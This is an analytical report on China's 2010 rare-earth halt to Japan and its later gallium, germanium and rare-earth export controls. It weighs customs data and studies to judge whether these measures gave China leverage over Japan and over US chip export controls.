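# China's 2010 rare-earth halt to Japan and its gallium and germanium controls as leverage against US chip controls

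## What does China control, and what was reported in 2010?

In September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japanese buyers. In July 2023, China announced that exports of two other metals, gallium and germanium, would require licenses. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for one year in November 2025. People cite both episodes in arguments over US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because they bear on whether China can retaliate by withholding minerals. Whether it can depends heavily on how and where producers make the three materials.

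### The materials and their uses

Rare earths are seventeen metals: the fifteen lanthanides, scandium and yttrium. They are fairly common in the Earth's crust but seldom occur in deposits rich enough to mine. Permanent magnets account for about 95 per cent of consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The strongest magnets combine neodymium and praseodymium with iron and boron, often with some dysprosium or terbium to improve performance. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones. Electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and weapons contain such magnets. Rare earths are also used in glass, ceramics, batteries and polishing powders. In the United States, their leading use is in catalysts, according to Johnston (2026) in *Rare Earths*, a yearly summary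 from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

Gallium is used mostly in compound semiconductors, chiefly gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which outperform silicon at some jobs, such as amplifying radio signals or converting power. Integrated circuits account for 73 per cent of US gallium consumption, and lasers, light-emitting diodes, light sensors and solar cells for another 26 per cent (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*). Fibre optics ranks first among US uses of germanium, followed by infrared lenses, semiconductors and solar cells, and radiation detectors (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). Adding a little germanium to the glass core of an optical fibre raises the core's refractive index, which keeps the light inside it.

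Neither gallium nor germanium is profitable to mine on its own, so both are recovered as byproducts. A ton of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains on average about 50 grams of gallium. When a refinery dissolves bauxite to extract alumina, some of the gallium dissolves too, and an operator with the right equipment can extract it from the solution by ion exchange. Zinc plants recover smaller amounts of gallium from their residues. Germanium comes from zinc-smelter residues and coal ash. The USGS argues in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) that supply may therefore respond little to price, since an alumina refinery will not process more bauxite because gallium prices have risen. It could install recovery equipment, but it would be selling into a tiny market. US imports of gallium metal cost about $15 million in 2025.

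### Where China's hold lies

Ore is plentiful outside China. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tons of gallium, according to Schnebele's summary, while production was about 900 tons in 2025. Australia mines the largest share of bauxite, 28 per cent according to Grohol and Veeh's *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023* (2023). In 2023 China produced up to 98 per cent of the world's gallium, but its share of mineral reserves was much smaller, ranging from 20 per cent for zinc ore to 52 per cent, according to the USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026).

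Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them into individual oxides is the hardest part of processing them. Other plants must then turn the oxides into metals, alloys and finally magnets. China's share rises along that chain. American companies mined minerals containing heavy rare earths in 2025, but as Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, none produced sustained commercial quantities of refined heavy rare earths, and the United States imported everything it used.

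| Material | China's share | Measure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | About half | Listed reserves | 2026 edition | Johnston |
| Rare earths | 69% (270,000 of 390,000 tons) | Mine output | 2025 | Johnston |
| Magnet rare earths | 60% | Mine output | 2024 | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths | 91% | Refined output | 2024 | IEA |
| Permanent magnets (sintered) | 94% | Manufacture | 2024 | IEA |
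| Heavy rare earths | 100% | Processing | 2023 edition | Grohol and Veeh |
| Light rare earths | 85% | Processing | 2023 edition | Grohol and Veeh |
| Gallium | 94% | Processing | 2023 edition | Grohol and Veeh |
| Gallium | 99% | Primary, low-purity output | 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium | 83% | Processing | 2023 edition | Grohol and Veeh |

The two gallium figures differ partly because production outside China has shrunk. Hungary stopped in 2015, Germany in 2016 and Ukraine most likely in 2022, which leaves Japan and Russia producing about 9 tons a year between them. *Study on the EU's list of Critical Raw Materials* (Blengini and Latunussa, 2020), an earlier edition of the EU study, gave China's share as 80 per cent. The 99 per cent figure also covers only newly produced, unrefined metal. Plants in other countries purify gallium and recycle factory scrap, so buyers outside China have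 somewhat more supply than the figure suggests.

Nobody has good data on germanium, because most producers do not publish their output. Tolcin calls China the leading producer but gives no share. Mining.com's *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion* puts China's share at 60 per cent of world supply, Grohol and Veeh put it at 83 per cent of processing, and Nath and Bean's *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* puts it at about 90 per cent of mined germanium. These estimates measure different things, so they should not be read as a trend.

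Rare-earth refining has become slightly less concentrated. New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia cut the top supplier's share from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

China gained this position in rare earths through lower production costs, weak environmental regulation and state investment (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*). The Mountain Pass mine in California, which led the world in the 1980s, stopped production in 2002. Rebuilding the industry elsewhere is slow because the know-how and machinery also moved to China. The IEA finds that one or two specialised firms supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity, and that refining projects outside the dominant supplier cost from 20 per cent to over 150 per cent more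 to build. In 2023 China also banned the export of its rare-earth processing and refining technology (Congressional Research Service, *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*).

### What AI hardware needs

AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so a cut in gallium or germanium supplies would not directly stop a factory from making them. China is also the largest producer of silicon metal, with a 76 per cent share in Grohol and Veeh's table, but neither the 2010 stoppage nor the gallium and germanium controls covered it.

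The three materials matter more for the equipment around the processor than for the processor itself. Data centres send traffic over optical fibre, which contains germanium, and the lasers and detectors at either end often use gallium compounds. Power converters also use gallium nitride, which switches fast and so wastes less energy than silicon when stepping voltage down. The IEA lists gallium, germanium and the magnet rare earths among the minor materials that high-tech industries depend on, and it counts the makers of servers and storage for AI data centres among those industries. Tolcin notes that silicon or gallium arsenide can replace germanium in certain electronics, though the IEA sees few substitutes for it in high-performance fibre.

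### Quotas, licences, bans and the US chip controls

An export quota limits how much of a material can leave the country in a year, regardless of the buyer's country. Under export licensing, officials decide case by case and can grant a licence, refuse it or delay a decision. Nath and Bean write that the rule China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced in 2023 required buyers to give details of how they would use the gallium or germanium and then wait for approval. Officials also learn a good deal about foreign supply chains from this process. An export ban prohibits sales to a named country or type of user, as the 2024 measure did for the United States.

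A quota cannot single out one country, and a ban does so publicly. Licensing and customs inspections can target a country quietly, and outsiders may struggle to tell a deliberate refusal from an ordinary delay. In 2010, China had a published rare-earth quota but no published rule targeting Japan.

The US chip controls work mostly by requiring export licences, which the government usually refuses for the most sensitive goods. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also applied the requirement to many products that foreign firms make with American technology. It widened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment in 2023, including some of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns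 onto silicon. Nath and Bean interpret China's mineral controls of 2023 to 2025 as a calibrated response to these measures and to tariffs.

### The events of 2010

China's rare-earth exports were shrinking before the trawler incident. The government had set export quotas since 2005, and Vekasi describes the early reductions as modest, under 10 per cent a year. In July 2010 MOFCOM cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent from the same period of 2009, which brought the 2010 total to just over 30,000 tons, about 40 per cent less than the year before. *The 2010 Senkaku crisis*, a case study from the NATO-affiliated StratCom COE, reports that China produced 97 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2009, and that Japan relied on China for around 90 per cent of its needs and took roughly half of China's rare-earth exports. Japanese officials were already asking Beijing to relax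 the quota when the dispute at sea began.

On 7 September the trawler collided with two Japanese Coast Guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and which China (as the Diaoyu) and Taiwan also claim. The Coast Guard detained the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and fourteen crew. China summoned the Japanese ambassador six times within a week and on 11 September suspended talks on joint gas and oil exploration in the East China Sea. Japan sent the crew home on 13 September but kept the captain. On 19 September it extended his detention, giving prosecutors until 29 September to decide on charges.

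Beijing broke off ministerial and provincial contacts the same day. On 20 September Chinese authorities arrested four Japanese nationals whom they accused of photographing military targets. Premier Wen Jiabao, in New York that week for United Nations meetings, demanded the captain's release and threatened further action if Japan refused.

The StratCom COE chronology dates the start of the stoppage to 21 September. According to press accounts, customs officials refused to process new orders and stopped dockers from loading cargoes that had already cleared. The restriction applied to unprocessed rare earths, such as salts, oxides and metals.

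The *New York Times* report that made the matter public appeared on 23 September, according to *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010), an editorial from the French research institute Ifri, but StratCom COE dates the first press reports a day earlier. The newspaper cited unnamed industry experts, who expected the halt to last initially until the end of the month. MOFCOM denied it at once. "There are no such measures," its spokesman Chen Rongkai said, according to Reuters' *China denies rare earth ban on Japan* (2010). Major traders in both countries told Reuters they had not heard of a ban, and an analyst at the consultancy Asian Metal pointed to the quota, which he said exporters had nearly used up for Europe and the United States as well. Japanese trading officials nevertheless spoke of a halt that week, according to Hoch's *China's Rare Earth Deposits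 Add Trade Tensions to Dispute With Japan* (2010). It remains disputed whether anyone in Beijing ordered one.

Japan released Zhan on 24 September, and he flew home on the 25th. Prosecutors never charged him, although Nath and Bean write that he stood trial. The executive summary of the StratCom COE study contains the same claim, but the study's later account contradicts it.

The captain's release did not end the delays. Japan's economy ministry, METI, surveyed 152 companies in October. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported some difficulty importing them. Wen told a business summit in Brussels on 6 October that China had not imposed an embargo and would not impose one. From 18 to 28 October, Chinese customs officials also held up shipments to the European Union and the United States, neither of which was involved in the captain's arrest.

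StratCom COE says shipments to Japan fully resumed on 29 November. METI's surveys support only an approximate date of late November. China had never announced a stoppage, so it issued no notice of its end that could be used to check either date.

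## Did China embargo Japan in 2010, and what did it gain?

China never announced an embargo, so the evidence for one comes from traders, officials and Japanese import records. People who speak of "the embargo" usually combine three claims: that Chinese officials delayed shipments, that Beijing ordered them to, and that the order targeted Japan. The evidence for the delays is strong. Beijing probably ordered them, but this is unproven. Japan was probably the target in September, though by late October shipments to other countries were delayed too.

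### The reports of a halt

All 31 rare-earth traders that answered METI's survey reported obstacles. According to Vekasi, a quarter faced new licensing paperwork that they could not complete, 35 per cent reported that customs had denied their export licences, and 45 per cent reported that officials had stopped their goods in the bonded area, where cargo waits for clearance. In some cases officials were holding every ship bound for Japan. Fewer than half of the firms that METI asked had replied, and those with a grievance were probably keener to do so. Vekasi also points out that Japanese officials and executives had reasons to exaggerate, but exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain why every trader that replied reported obstacles.

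*Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, collects statements from the time. On 24 September the newspaper Asahi quoted an executive at a rare-earth manufacturer in China, whom customs officials had told to stop exports until the 29th. Japanese prosecutors also had until the 29th to decide whether to charge the trawler captain, which is hard to explain if the stoppage was only about quotas. Traders said that even producers with plenty of quota left had been "dissuaded" from exporting, and industry observers did not expect the quota to run out before late October.

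Ministers on both sides came close to confirming a halt. Chen Deming, China's commerce minister, suggested on 26 September that Chinese companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. Two days later Banri Kaieda, Japan's minister for economic and fiscal policy, spoke of a "de-facto export prohibition". Japanese officials later told researchers that their government had understood at the time that Beijing had issued an order. In late 2012 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that China had not admitted to sanctions but had in reality halted shipments. This is the closest thing to an admission published in China, but it appeared two years later, during another quarrel between the two countries over the islands, and the passage names nobody who gave an order.

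The main sceptic is the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013). Some of Johnston's Chinese contacts thought that customs officers had slowed approvals on their own initiative because they expected relations with Japan to worsen. Johnston considers that unusually bold for a Chinese bureaucracy. He thinks a leadership decision is possible because the reported start coincided with Wen's demands in New York. METI's findings fit a leadership decision somewhat better, since obstacles at both the licensing stage and the port suggest that more than one office took part.

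### Johnston's test of the import figures

Johnston's doubts come mainly from Japanese customs data. Four ports (Kobe, Osaka, Tokyo and Yokohama) handle the vast majority of Japan's rare-earth imports, and Japanese customs sorts them into six categories, which makes 24 monthly series. Johnston reasons that if Beijing had ordered an embargo, imports should have dropped sharply in all 24.

| Months compared | Series that rose | What a complete halt from 21 September to late November would predict |
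|---|---|---|
| August to September | 46% (11 of 24) | Arrivals stop for the last few days of September |
| September to October | 17% (4 of 24) | Every series falls to about zero |
| October to November | 41% (about 10 of 24) | Every series stays at about zero |

The September figures are a weak test of whether shipments stopped. Johnston puts the voyage at three to five days, so a cargo that left on 20 September, the day before the reported halt, reached Japan between the 23rd and the 25th. A complete halt would therefore have removed only the last five to seven days of September's arrivals, about a fifth of the month, and the total could easily still have risen from August. October is a stronger test, because a halt lasting until late November would have stopped all of that month's arrivals.

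Four of the 24 series rose in October, which rules out a complete ban, but Johnston acknowledges that many of the others fell. Wang and colleagues report that customs offices began clearing some cargo again a few days after the captain's release, so a partial restriction would have produced much the same pattern. A nearly exhausted quota would have too. The November rises are hard to reconcile with the strict version of either explanation, because the *New York Times* was still reporting a ban on 11 November and an exhausted quota would not have refilled before January.

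Johnston also checked whether imports of the same material fell at several ports at the same time, and found no relationship in about two-thirds of cases. This would be evidence against a central order if shipments normally rose and fell together, but the trade is erratic. Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*, finds that Chinese records since 2021 show no exports of one rare-earth metal in 23 of 62 months. If the trade was as irregular in 2010, a rise or fall in a single monthly series is weak evidence about policy.

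Wang and colleagues object that monthly totals are too coarse to capture delays that varied from week to week, and that broad categories mix cheap light rare earths with valuable heavy ones. The second objection is more serious because Japanese customs codes identify cerium, lanthanum and yttrium but, as Vekasi notes, lump the other elements together, so the data can't show whether dysprosium shipments stopped. Johnston's clearest counterexamples are both abundant, cheap elements. Cerium imports rose at Kobe in October, and lanthanum imports fell only gradually at Yokohama. Yttrium imports fell at all the ports between August and October. Wang and colleagues also suggest that supplies from other countries could have hidden a fall in Chinese shipments, but the series Johnston charts count only imports from China.

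By 2013 the embargo had become a standard example of economic coercion. King and Armstrong (2013), in *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, questioned this account and named the International Crisis Group and the economist Paul Krugman among those who had repeated it. The import data justify their caution about the word "ban", but do not outweigh the traders' testimony that something changed on 21 September.

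It is harder to tell whether China singled out Japan. Japan bought at least half of China's rare-earth exports, so a general slowdown would have hurt it most, and METI's survey included no comparison with European or American buyers. The timing and the reported instruction to stop until the 29th suggest that China targeted Japan, but the later delays to European and American cargoes suggest a broader slowdown, perhaps caused by officials enforcing the reduced quota.

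### The captain, the islands and the market

Japan released the captain within four days of the reported start of the halt. Cargo that had left China earlier was still arriving, so the halt can hardly have caused shortages at Japanese factories by then. The prospect of a long stoppage may have worried the government, but the first press reports had appeared only a day or two before the release. Japan also faced the frozen contacts, the four arrests, Wen's threat, and China's moves to discourage tourism to Japan and exclude Japanese companies from bidding on public projects. No study separates the effect of the rare-earth halt from that of the other measures. The delays also continued for two months after the release, which is odd if their only purpose was to free the captain.

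Wang and colleagues think Beijing acted opportunistically. The two governments had been negotiating over rare-earth quotas only weeks earlier, so Chinese officials knew how much rare earths mattered to Japan. Vekasi judges that China failed on the larger issue, because Japan kept control of the islands and effectively nationalised them in 2012.

Rare-earth prices had been low and stable for years before they spiked in the summer of 2011. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Eugene Gholz argued that the market then quickly eroded China's advantage. Exporters smuggled material around the quotas, new mines started up outside China, and manufacturers found ways to use less. Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes made the case at length in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, concluding that firms along the supply chain can blunt sanctions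 by adjusting, even where one country dominates production.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found that, over the longer term, China's export restrictions were followed by a surge in rare-earth innovation in other countries. Exports also surged from those countries' industries that depend heavily on rare earths, which China had hoped to attract. These results concern the export restrictions in general, and the largest quota cut came two months before the trawler collision. They are good evidence about the effects of a prolonged supply restriction, but not about those of a few weeks of customs delays.

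The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas and China's export duties at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012. In 2014 the WTO rejected China's argument that it was protecting the environment, and China dropped the quotas the following year. The case concerned published rules, so the WTO never ruled on whether there had been an embargo.

### Japan's diversification

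On 1 October 2010, with shipments still delayed, METI invited companies to propose ways of reducing dependence on Chinese rare earths. It offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million) in subsidies and accepted 160 projects from 110 companies. Only seven sought new sources of supply. Another 65 aimed to use less or find substitutes, 62 involved recycling, and 26 were for trials and assessments of facilities. The foreign ministry and JOGMEC, a state resources agency, pursued mining projects abroad. Some of these efforts had begun before the dispute. Sumitomo, for example, formed a rare-earth venture with Kazakhstan's state nuclear company in June 2010.

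Vekasi measures the result with an index of diversification, which was about 0.2 for Japan from 2005 to 2009 and later rose to about 0.6. The index is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each supplier country's share of Japan's imports, adjusted for the number of suppliers. Before that adjustment, the index is 0.18 if China supplies 90 per cent and one other country 10 per cent (1 − 0.81 − 0.01), and 0.56 if China supplies 60 per cent and two others 20 per cent each.

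To find out why, Vekasi used a vector error correction model, which estimates how several series move together over time. The data were monthly, from 2005 to 2014, and covered the diversification index, Chinese prices relative to world prices, and unused quota. Vekasi treated the reported ban as an outside shock, represented either by a variable that switches on in September 2010 or by the volume of Google searches for rare earths. The ban still helped explain Japan's diversification after the model allowed for prices and quotas. The American index also rose between 2010 and 2012 but then fell back to about 0.4. Vekasi takes this reversal as evidence that political pressure, and not just market conditions, drove Japan's effort.

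That conclusion is plausible, but the timing leaves room for doubt. Japan's index jumped sharply twice, in February 2009, well before the dispute, and in November 2011, a few months after the price spike. A variable marking the period from September 2010 onward also captures the effects of anything else that changed in that period, which is why Vekasi added the search data.

China supplied over 90 per cent of Japan's rare-earth imports by quantity before 2010 and about 60 per cent in early 2018. By then, Japan's imports from the rest of Asia were worth more than those from China. Japan's dependence on China fell by less than these figures suggest, because many of the imports from Vietnam originated in Chinese mines, and the totals don't show how much Japan still relied on China for heavy rare earths.

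### The 2026 controls on Japan

China tested that reliance in 2026, this time with a published rule. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a response by Japan's forces. On 6 January 2026, MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to Japan's military, for military purposes, and to any other user who would help strengthen Japan's military power, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *日媒：中国稀土磁体对日出口环比下降近35%* (2026). China's foreign ministry says it wants to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and any attempt to acquire nuclear weapons (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026).

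Analysts using Chinese customs data soon disagreed over whether China had cut Japan off. Evenett compared Chinese exports from November 2025 to April 2026 with those in the same months of the four previous years and found no support for the claim. The Kyodo news agency found that China had shipped no dysprosium, no terbium and no unalloyed yttrium or scandium to Japan since January (Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*). More recent customs figures appear in Sputnik's *中国7月对日稀土磁体出口减半* (2026), China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026) and, for yttrium, Sputnik's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026).

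| Chinese exports to Japan | Period | Amount or change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium metal | Nov 2025–Apr 2026 | 13% above four-year average | Evenett |
| Terbium metal | Nov 2025–Apr 2026 | 52% below average, but within past range | Evenett |
| Magnets | Nov 2025–Apr 2026 | 1,400 tons, 50% above average | Evenett |
| Dysprosium and terbium | From January 2026 | None | Japan Today |
| Magnets | July 2026 | 111 tons, down about half on a year earlier | Sputnik |
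| Magnets | August 2026 | 212 tons, down 17% on a year earlier | China Economic Review |
| Yttrium oxide | Jan–Sept 2026 | 18 tons, against 887 a year earlier | Sputnik |

The different periods explain much of the disagreement. Evenett's six months include November and December 2025, before the ban. Two months of normal or hurried buying could bring the dysprosium total up to average even if no shipments followed, especially in such an irregular trade. The Thai news site RYT9, in *ญี่ปุ่นเผชิญวิกฤตแร่หายาก หลังจีนจำกัดส่งออกต่อเนื่อง* (2026), dates the stop in dysprosium and terbium exports to November, which fits Evenett's total only if some shipments left that month. Magnet exports to Japan fell sharply just after Evenett's period ended. They stayed above 200 tons a month until February, slipped to just over 180 in March and April, and dropped to about 120 in May.

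Most of the remaining difference comes from product codes. Evenett counted metals and finished magnets but not oxides and other compounds, so the study did not cover the collapse in yttrium oxide. Dysprosium also reaches Japan as an alloy with iron, which customs authorities normally class as a ferro-alloy rather than a rare-earth metal. A Nikkei analysis of Japanese import records, reposted in 华侨网's *日本：这四个月，从中国进口，零* (2026), found that Japan imported 13 tons of this alloy in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than in the first half of 2024. None came from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that a little did in March or April. Evenett's figures are therefore compatible with Kyodo's, but they no longer support the conclusion that Japanese buyers were getting normal supplies.

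The yttrium data also show that the controls were selective. China's worldwide exports of yttrium oxide fell by 26 per cent to 934 tons in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting sales to Japan from the totals gives about 375 tons for all other buyers in 2025 and about 915 in 2026, so their purchases more than doubled while sales to Japan nearly ceased. No comparable evidence exists for 2010.

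Magnet tonnage is a less reliable guide because it does not show how many of the magnets contain heavy rare earths. Industry sources in Sputnik's *日媒：中国对日稀土磁体出口持续低迷，6月仅128吨* (2026) said licences for magnets with dysprosium were extremely hard to get, and China tended to grant them only when a car plant or other factory was about to stop. The magnet maker Proterial could get some rare-earth licences until November 2025 but none by July 2026, according to the Nikkei analysis.

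After fifteen years of diversification, Japan had more suppliers but not enough material. In the first half of 2026 it bought yttrium from 12 countries and regions besides China, up from three in the same months of 2024, yet its imports fell by 74 per cent to 204 tons. Naumova (2026), relaying the *Financial Times* in *Kommersant*, reports that in October yttrium cost $9 a kilogram inside China and more than $1,150 outside it, and that Japan had asked the United States to press China for relief. The newspaper reported that Japan's stocks would last only a few months, but the Japanese government denied that yttrium was about to run out.

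China stopped shipping some gallium products to Japan in January and resumed gallium exports after four months, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026). Kyodo found that germanium exports to Japan did not change significantly.

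## Did the gallium and germanium controls hurt the United States?

China's controls made both metals far more expensive outside China, and US imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025. No published figures show that American manufacturers produced less as a result. But the figures are weakest for the uses where a shortage would do the most harm, such as infrared optics and military radar.

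### The rules from 2023 to 2027

On 3 July 2023 MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* lists gallium metal and seven of its compounds, including gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, and germanium as metal, ingots, dioxide, tetrachloride and a few other forms. The rule covers sales to every country, and exporters apply through provincial commerce offices. Suppliers halted shipments while they waited for licences. By 21 September MOFCOM had approved some applications, according to Xinhua (2023).

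The second measure, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), usually called Announcement 46, came on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Its first clause prohibits exports of any dual-use item to US military users or for military uses. Its second clause bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and requires stricter checks on graphite. Anyone in any country who transfers Chinese-made goods to an American buyer in breach of these rules is legally liable.

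China suspended the second clause in November 2025, after the Busan truce, until 27 November 2026. Three days before that date, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The first clause remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and so does the 2023 licensing rule. An American company can therefore buy Chinese gallium today if MOFCOM licenses the sale and neither the buyer nor the use is military.

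### The $3.4 billion estimate

In November 2024, a month before the ban, the USGS estimated that US gross domestic product (GDP) would fall by $3.4 billion if China's net exports of gallium and germanium to the whole world stopped for a year. That scenario is broader than the ban, although people often quote the figure as the ban's cost.

The calculation begins with the amount of metal left outside China and its price. China's net exports in 2022 were about 159 tons of gallium and 35 tons of germanium. The USGS subtracted these from supply and then allowed for stocks and idle capacity elsewhere. It also estimated elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to price. A 1 per cent rise in the price of gallium reduces demand by about 0.53 per cent and increases supply by about 0.40 per cent. If P is the old price and P′ the new one, the price must rise until

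share of supply lost = (P′/P)^0.40 − (P′/P)^(−0.53)

By this calculation, the price of gallium would rise to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Buyers outside China would have 39.5 per cent less of the metal, since 1 − 2.6^(−0.53) is about 0.4. The price of germanium would rise by only 26 per cent and the quantity would fall by 5.5 per cent, because other countries have larger stocks and more capacity. Those stocks alone could replace 58 per cent of China's net germanium exports.

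The USGS then assumed that the United States would lose the same proportion of its supply as everyone else. Using a table of what 405 industries buy from one another, it looked for the pattern of output closest to the actual 2021 economy that the remaining gallium and germanium could support. It also estimated how much of each industry's output uses the metals, so that a gallium shortage would not shut down chip production that uses only silicon. The estimated loss was $3.1 billion for gallium alone and $0.4 billion for germanium alone. For both metals together, the range was $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Nearly half of the gallium loss fell on semiconductor manufacturing.

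*Beyond Rare Earths*, a 2025 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites the US Geological Survey (USGS) for a loss of $8 billion from a gallium embargo. That is roughly the top of the USGS range for gallium. The central USGS estimate is 0.013 per cent of GDP.

Higher metal prices account for only 6.1 per cent of the modelled loss from gallium and 2.2 per cent of that from germanium, because the metals cost little compared with the devices that contain them. Almost all of this loss comes from factories being unable to get enough metal. The ban could therefore have done close to $3.4 billion of harm only if American factories ran short.

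### What American buyers imported and used

Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) conclude that the controls did not hurt the United States and that they failed. Their paper, *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, was published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. They ask whether US consumption fell, whether buyers found other suppliers or materials, and whether prices rose, and they give consumption the most weight. They count a price rise as a success for China only if it fails to attract new producers. Their evidence comes largely from the yearly USGS summaries. The table uses the latest editions, by Schnebele for gallium and Tolcin for germanium, whose 2025 figures are estimates.

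| United States | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 8,890 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg, gross weight) | 306,000 | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 17,100 | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Gallium stocks held by consumers, year end (kg) | 2,810 | 2,780 | 3,340 | 3,410 | 3,400 |
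| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 13,000 | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium metal exports (kg) | 5,500 | 6,600 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg of germanium) | 17,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe ($ per kg) | 1,187 | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

Reported gallium consumption dipped in 2023 and then recovered almost to its 2022 level. Manufacturers' own stocks grew, so the recovery did not come from running them down. On this measure, Kumar and Kotasthane are right that the ban caused no visible disruption.

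But reported consumption leaves out most of the gallium that enters the country. Kumar and Kotasthane treat it as including the gallium in wafers, but it can't include all the gallium in imported wafers. Gallium makes up about 48 per cent of gallium arsenide by weight, so the wafers imported in 2025 contained about 53 tons, nearly three times reported consumption. Those imported in 2022 contained about 200 tons. CSIS likewise suggests that the United States may use up to 200 tons a year once imported wafers, magnets and light-emitting diodes are counted. Wafer imports have fallen by three-quarters since 2022.

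The controls probably caused little of that fall directly. By Kumar and Kotasthane's figures, China supplied an average of only 4.8 per cent of US gallium arsenide imports between January 2021 and July 2023, and the largest drop came in a year when licensing applied for just five months. Imports in 2022 had also been unusually high. Demand may have weakened, or wafer makers in other countries may have struggled to get Chinese gallium, but import totals don't show which. Kumar and Kotasthane attribute the fall to an expansion of American wafer production, but Schnebele, whom they cite, reports only that such production continued.

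Imports of gallium metal rose by 14 tons in 2025, slightly more than doubling, while reported consumption and manufacturers' stocks barely changed. Some of the extra metal probably went into stocks not counted in the USGS figures, such as those held by traders. Kumar and Kotasthane put the increase in imports at almost 400 per cent because they measure it in dollars rather than by weight.

Germanium is harder to judge because the USGS has published no estimate of US consumption since 2021, when it was 30 tons. Kumar and Kotasthane acknowledge this but conclude that consumption held up. One explanation they suggest is that companies stocked up on metal in 2023 and 2024. The trade figures make that plausible. Imports of germanium metal exceeded exports by about 7.5 tons a year in 2021 and 2022, by 16 tons in 2023, and by 12 tons in 2024. If consumption did not change, buyers had stockpiled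 about 13 tons by the end of 2024. In 2025 the United States exported as much germanium metal as it imported. If that continued, the stockpile would have lasted until about the autumn of 2026.

Kumar and Kotasthane's other evidence is weaker. They point to the recovery in germanium dioxide imports, but Tolcin thinks buyers were probably stocking up before possible tariffs on Canadian goods. The dioxide is also used mostly in optical fibre, while infrared lenses require the metal. Kumar and Kotasthane assume that the US government drew on its germanium stockpile. It had planned to release up to 5 tons in the 2025 fiscal year, but public data no longer show whether it did.

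### Chinese metal arriving through third countries

China's share of US gallium metal imports fell from 55 per cent in 2016–2019 to 18 per cent in 2021–2024, and Canada, Japan and Germany became leading suppliers. Kumar and Kotasthane regard this as successful diversification, most of which happened before the controls began. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, published just after the ban, called it "largely symbolic" and reported that China had shipped no gallium or germanium metal directly to the United States in the previous year.

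American buyers probably went on using Chinese gallium during the ban by importing it through other countries, though some of it may have left China earlier. The United States imported 25 tons of gallium metal in 2025. Even if it had bought all 9 tons of primary gallium produced outside China, at least 16 tons must have come from recycled scrap, old stocks or gallium first produced in China. Japan's refineries, for example, use roughly 60 per cent Chinese gallium and 40 per cent scrap, according to CSIS. Steady American consumption in 2025 therefore does not show that buyers could manage without Chinese gallium.

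Rerouting can explain much less of the germanium supply. China exported only 7,520 kilograms of germanium metal worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36,656 kilograms in the same months of 2023. Belgium and Germany, which had supplied about half of US metal imports, received just under 4 tons of that between them. Even if they had sent all of it on to the United States, it could not have made up for the 14-ton fall in US imports. Tolcin attributes the fall in US imports to the ban. If direct shipments from China had already stopped, the ban must have had more than a symbolic effect, either by discouraging sellers in other countries or by leaving them with less to sell.

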